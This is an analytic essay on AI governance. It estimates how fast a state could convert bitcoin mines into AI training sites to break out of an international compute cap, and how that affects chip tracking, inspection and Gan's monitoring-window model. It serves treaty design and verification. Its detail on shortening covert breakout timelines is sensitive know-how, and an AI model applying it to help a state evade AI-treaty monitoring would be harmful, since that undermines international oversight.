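About 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt looks reasonable for recent Nvidia chips. It may be a little low, since "more than 50,000" is a minimum and newer equipment does better. For example, Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Dalton 1 & 2* implies about 1,140 per megawatt for Nvidia's B300 at another Core Scientific site. All these figures are for full halls, and a new hall may be partly empty. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that Denton had 65,000 H100-equivalents, but the roughly 16,000 GPUs that TheEnergyMag reported there two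 weeks later amount to only 40,000.

Chinese chips provide much less computing per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data center in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW, or 476 per megawatt. That ratio is less certain, because Epoch AI estimated the power partly from the site's cooling equipment. Still, a state that had to rely on Huawei's chips would get about half as much computing from the same mine.

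The table shows the formula's results for one mine and three countries, using the earlier estimates of mining load. The training times are for 5 × 10²⁶ operations and assume that all the chips in each row of the table work as one system.

| | Mining load | IT power for AI | H100-equivalents it could run | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One mine | 100 MW | 70 MW | 70,000 | 7 months |
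| Kazakhstan | 300 MW | 126–210 MW | 126,000–210,000 | 10–17 weeks |
| China, Nvidia chips | 2,300 MW | 970–1,610 MW | 1.0–1.6 million | 9–15 days |
| China, Huawei chips | 2,300 MW | 970–1,610 MW | 460,000–770,000 | 3–5 weeks |
| United States | 6,900 MW | 2,900–4,800 MW | 2.9–4.8 million | 3–5 days |

The first row is the most reliable because Marble was an actual 100 MW mine that became a 65 MW data center. The American and Chinese times are unrealistically short, since no country could run all its mines as a single computer. But they do show that a large mining country has many times the power needed for a run of this size.

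American capacity could be higher still. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a federal estimate of 10,275 MW, with individual sites of up to 500 MW. If the sites' grid connections remain available, they could support 4.3 to 7.2 million H100-equivalents.

### From chips to training time

The time a training run takes depends on its size, the number of chips and how well the software uses them:

training time = total operations ÷ (H100-equivalents × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × utilization).

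The middle number is an H100's peak 16-bit operations per second. Utilization is the share of that peak used for useful work, and 40% is a fair assumption for a large run. On these assumptions, 100,000 H100-equivalents do about 10²⁶ operations a month. Denton's 253,000 would reach 5 × 10²⁶ in 58 days.

That is the size of Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run. But Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and companies rarely publish the size of newer runs. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Seventeen months of growth at that rate would put today's largest runs near 5 × 10²⁷ operations, ten times the size of Grok 4. Denton would need 19 months for a run of that size, while Colossus 2, which Epoch AI now puts at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, would need a little over three months.

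A converted mine of Denton's size could therefore match the frontier of 2025 quickly but today's frontier only slowly. By Epoch AI's records, it would have been the largest AI data center in the world in the spring of 2025. The capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months, so the mine now has about a sixth of it. If an agreement froze the size of AI data centers, mines would also stop falling further behind.

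How much a mine helps depends heavily on where negotiators set the cap. Of the four proposals Koopmanschap and Barten list, MIRI's has the lowest limit, 10²⁴ operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose 10²⁵, while *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would prohibit runs above 10²⁷. The table compares the 100 MW mine and Denton with a 750 MW mine, the size of Childress.

| Size of run, in operations | 100 MW mine | Denton | 750 MW mine |
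| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ (MIRI limit) | 10 hours | 3 hours | 80 minutes |
| 10²⁵ (Al Ramiah and colleagues' limit) | 4 days | 28 hours | 13 hours |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 7 months | 2 months | 4 weeks |
| 10²⁷ (limit in the other two proposals) | 14 months | 4 months | 8 weeks |
| 5 × 10²⁷ (today's frontier, if the trend held) | almost 6 years | 19 months | 9 months |

A state hardly needs a mine to exceed the lowest caps. It could pass MIRI's limit in six weeks with one megawatt of gross power, which many buildings have. Mines make the most difference for runs of roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, which need tens or hundreds of megawatts for several months. One ordinary mine is too small for runs at the top of the table's range.

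Some proposals also cap the speed of a cluster. *A Narrow Path* would prohibit more than 10¹⁹ operations per second and *Keep the Future Human* more than 10²⁰, which are roughly the speeds of 10,000 and 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. A 100 MW mine filled with recent AI chips would be well over the first limit but under the second.

All the times in the table would halve if training used 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilization, because Nvidia's chips do it twice as fast. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs use 8-bit arithmetic.

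They could also be longer, because a training run is only the last step in making a model. Epoch AI explains that companies first use a lot of computing to run experiments, generate training data and train models that they never release. If this preparation took as much computing as the final run, Denton would need four months in all. A state could skip some of it by copying methods that others have proved, and Epoch AI expects such a follower to pay only a fraction of the original cost. The state might also start from a published model and train it further. MIRI's team worried enough about this to set a separate limit on further training of existing models, at a tenth of the main one.

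### Conversion time and training time

Breakout time includes both the conversion and the training run. The conversion schedules given earlier were for mines that end up with 100 to 150 MW of IT load. At 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, a site of that size would take three to five months to complete a training run as large as Grok 4's.

| Schedule | Conversion | Training | Breakout time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
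| Commercial | 14–24 months | 3–5 months | 17–29 months |
| Prioritized | 8–12 months | 3–5 months | 11–17 months |
| Minimum-standard | 4–8 months | 3–5 months | 7–13 months |

Conversion takes longer than training on the first two schedules, and the two can take about equal time on the fastest. For a smaller run, conversion takes nearly all the time, since a site that takes half a year to convert would pass a cap of 10²⁵ operations after two or three days of training. With 100,000 H100-equivalents and a six-month conversion, training takes longer than conversion only for runs above about 6 × 10²⁶ operations.

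A state in a hurry would do better to start training before the whole site is ready. Denton's first half was ready 16 months after construction began, and the second half four months later. The first half alone could have finished a training run the size of Grok 4's in 3.8 months, just before the rest opened. A state that started on the first half would have finished about 20 months after construction began, compared with 22 if it had waited for the full campus. In general, waiting for a site to double in size saves time only if the wait is shorter than half the training time on the chips already running.

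This also limits the value of very large mines. Once a state has enough power to finish its run in two or three months, adding megawatts saves only weeks, while converting the site faster can save months.

### Whether the state has the chips

In many countries, chips would run out before mining power did. Kazakhstan's mines could house up to 210,000 H100-equivalents, but the country would first have to acquire the chips. Epoch AI estimates that servers and network equipment cost $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so filling those mines would cost $3.3 to $5.5 billion. Suppliers might also refuse to sell to a state suspected of planning a breakout.

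China has more chips, but it too may run short of chips before it runs short of power. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips are attributed to China. Many of these are slower than an H100. Most are presumably in data centers that already have power, so China would need mines only for the rest.

New production wouldn't quickly change this. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that even if the company smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also forecasts that the country's shortage will worsen as demand grows.

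Chip exports to China could make buildings the bottleneck instead of chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 uses about as much power as an H100, so three million would have an IT load of 3.8 GW, more than twice what China's mines could supply. Because the bottleneck can change from one year to the next, an estimate of breakout time has to start from the number of chips a state could put into a new site in the month being assessed.

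The United States is the opposite case. It has the chips and the largest mining industry, but also most of the world's large AI data centers. It would gain most from its mines if an agreement had closed those data centers and left the chips in warehouses.

### Whether it has other power

A state with spare generation and spare transformers gains little from a mine. China has enough power and land for all the chips it can plausibly make. Its government could connect a new data hall to an underused power line about as easily as take over a mine, and many Chinese mines are small or in poor locations.

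Ordinary data centers are an even better alternative. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite estimates that about 500 data centers worldwide have more than 10 MW of capacity and that over 80% of data center power goes to work other than AI. These buildings already have cooling, backup power and fiber. Core Scientific's former Hewlett Packard building in Austin was ready for CoreWeave within a few months, far sooner than any of its mines. Many older data centers couldn't cool the densest racks, but an unconverted mine couldn't either.

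A mine's main advantage is that nobody else depends on it. Clearing 100 MW of ordinary servers would take down services that banks, hospitals and ministries use. A government that wanted to keep the economy running would therefore use its mines, though one that cared only about speed would probably take the data centers first.

A mine would therefore save a state anywhere from no time to more than a year. It would save none if the chips are still in their racks or the state has a suitable data center to spare. In a country with spare power but no finished hall, a mine might save a few months of work on the connection. Where the grid is crowded and generators are scarce, about a year is a fair estimate, as in the earlier comparison of American projects. A state that would otherwise have to order large transformers could save two years, but it would save much less if it were willing to take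 transformers from another industrial site.

### Whether the sites can work together

Even a country with plenty of mining power may have it spread across too many sites for the largest training runs. If trends continue, the largest run in late 2027 could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. That would take about 3.6 GW of mining power, and only the United States has that much. A state with smaller mines would also have to connect dozens of them.

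Developers can already train a model across several sites. Google trained Gemini Ultra in more than one data center, using groups of 4,096 chips. Scher and Thiergart cite public estimates of 12 to 19 groups, or about 49,000 to 78,000 chips. Each group trained a complete copy of the model on different data, and the groups combined their results after every step.

Mines linked by ordinary fiber couldn't practically exchange results after every training step. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Sending that much over a link of 100 gigabits per second takes 160 seconds. If a training step lasts ten seconds and the sites exchange a full set of results after each one, the chips spend 94% of their time waiting. Exchanging once every hundred steps adds only 16% to the time those steps take, but the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges,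 so the run may need more steps to reach the same quality.

Scher and Thiergart expect that developers will be able to train this way at large scale, at a cost a government could accept. In their example, a state uses 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each instead of one with 100,000. They argue that it could easily afford to pay 30% more for this, though the 30% is illustrative rather than measured. If the entire 30% were extra training time, a run the size of Grok 4 would take a little over six months instead of just under five.

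That penalty is small compared with the work of converting 20 sites, and the run can't reach full size until the last site is ready. A few large mines are therefore much more useful to a state in breakout than many small ones with the same total power. The MIRI draft would make small sites even harder to combine, because it restricts research into training methods that work across scattered facilities.

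### Tracking chips or tracking power

If chips are usually the scarcer input, inspectors might do better to track chips instead of mines. Scher and Thiergart argue for putting chips first, though they compare chips with data centers and don't discuss mines in particular.

They first argue that power use alone is a poor way to tell which buildings contain AI chips. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and thousands of other buildings draw that much. Power also becomes a weaker guide over time, because each year's chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt as the previous year's. At that rate, five years of progress would cut the power needed for a given run by about 90%.

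Scher and Thiergart also point out that chips are closer to what an agreement restricts. An inspector who visits every large data center will mostly find ordinary servers, sometimes in buildings that hold government secrets, and will still have to find out whether there are AI chips inside. Finally, chips are easier to track from the start, because fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones. They would still monitor data center construction, but they consider chip tracking more reliable.

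The case is even stronger for mines than for data centers. A mine can't train AI models without AI chips, because its mining machines can't do that work. If inspectors knew where every AI chip was and could stop any of them from being moved, the number of mines in a country would hardly matter.

But rivals can't learn from chip tracking how long they have to respond. Suppose inspectors report that a state has broken the seals on a warehouse with 70,000 H100-equivalents. Its rivals may have a year or more before training starts if the state has no building with power, but perhaps only weeks if it has a 100 MW mine with new cooling pipes. A list of large mines and their equipment would help them tell which situation they face. Scher and Thiergart's 6 MW example is a good reason not to inspect every small mine, but the list could be short because the sites that could support a run of 10²⁶ operations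 or more are much larger and fewer.

As chips become more efficient, a mine with a fixed grid connection can run more computing each time its owner installs newer ones. If efficiency grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, the 100 MW mine's 70,000 H100-equivalents would become 112,000 after one year and 179,000 after two. The MIRI draft would slow this by restricting the design of more efficient chips. An agreement without such a rule would have to keep lowering the size at which a mine counts as large.

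### What a saved month does to the response

Gan's model of a pause between two countries shows why a few months can matter. The leader's response window is the time the country behind would need to catch up in secret, minus the time the leader needs to restart its own program. A shorter window leaves monitors less time to find the violation, and the search effort they need is inversely proportional to its length.

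In the main example, the window is 12 months at the start of the pause, and monitors must be able to make about 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. That rate is enough to make cheating not worthwhile in the model, even though a state that tried it would still succeed 68% of the time. Neither country will pay for more than 0.056 findings a month, so the agreement fails in month 18.9, when the window drops below 6.89 months and a higher rate is needed. Each month taken off the window throughout ends the agreement about four months sooner, in month 14.8 if the window is one month shorter and month 10.9 if it is two months shorter.

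Gan gets those results by varying the leader's restart time, but a faster breakout shortens the window in the same way. The model assumes the country behind can start at once on computers it already has. If its chips are in storage, it must first house them, and that delay gives the other side longer to react. Housing them in a mine shortens the delay.

By month 24 of the pause, the window has shrunk to 5.74 months, too short for the agreement to hold. If the country that is behind also needed six months to convert a mine, the window would be about 11.7 months, and the agreement would hold comfortably. If it had prepared the mine in advance and needed only one month to install the chips, the window would be about 6.7 months, just under the minimum. Both totals are slightly too high, because computing capacity would keep growing during the work. They also depend on monitors being able to discover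 the conversion as easily as the training.

The exact dates deserve little weight, because halving the cost of monitoring in Gan's illustrative example moves the failure from month 18.9 to month 31.8. The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, even though in its main example a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause would fall behind for a while but still be first to reach AI that outperforms the best human experts.

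A saved month matters most between closely matched rivals. If the country behind had as much computing capacity as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and at the baseline monitoring cost the agreement could never start. If that country's chips were in storage and it had no powered building for them, it would need a year or more before it could begin catching up. A mine that cut this wait to four months would reduce the total time to about 8.4 months.
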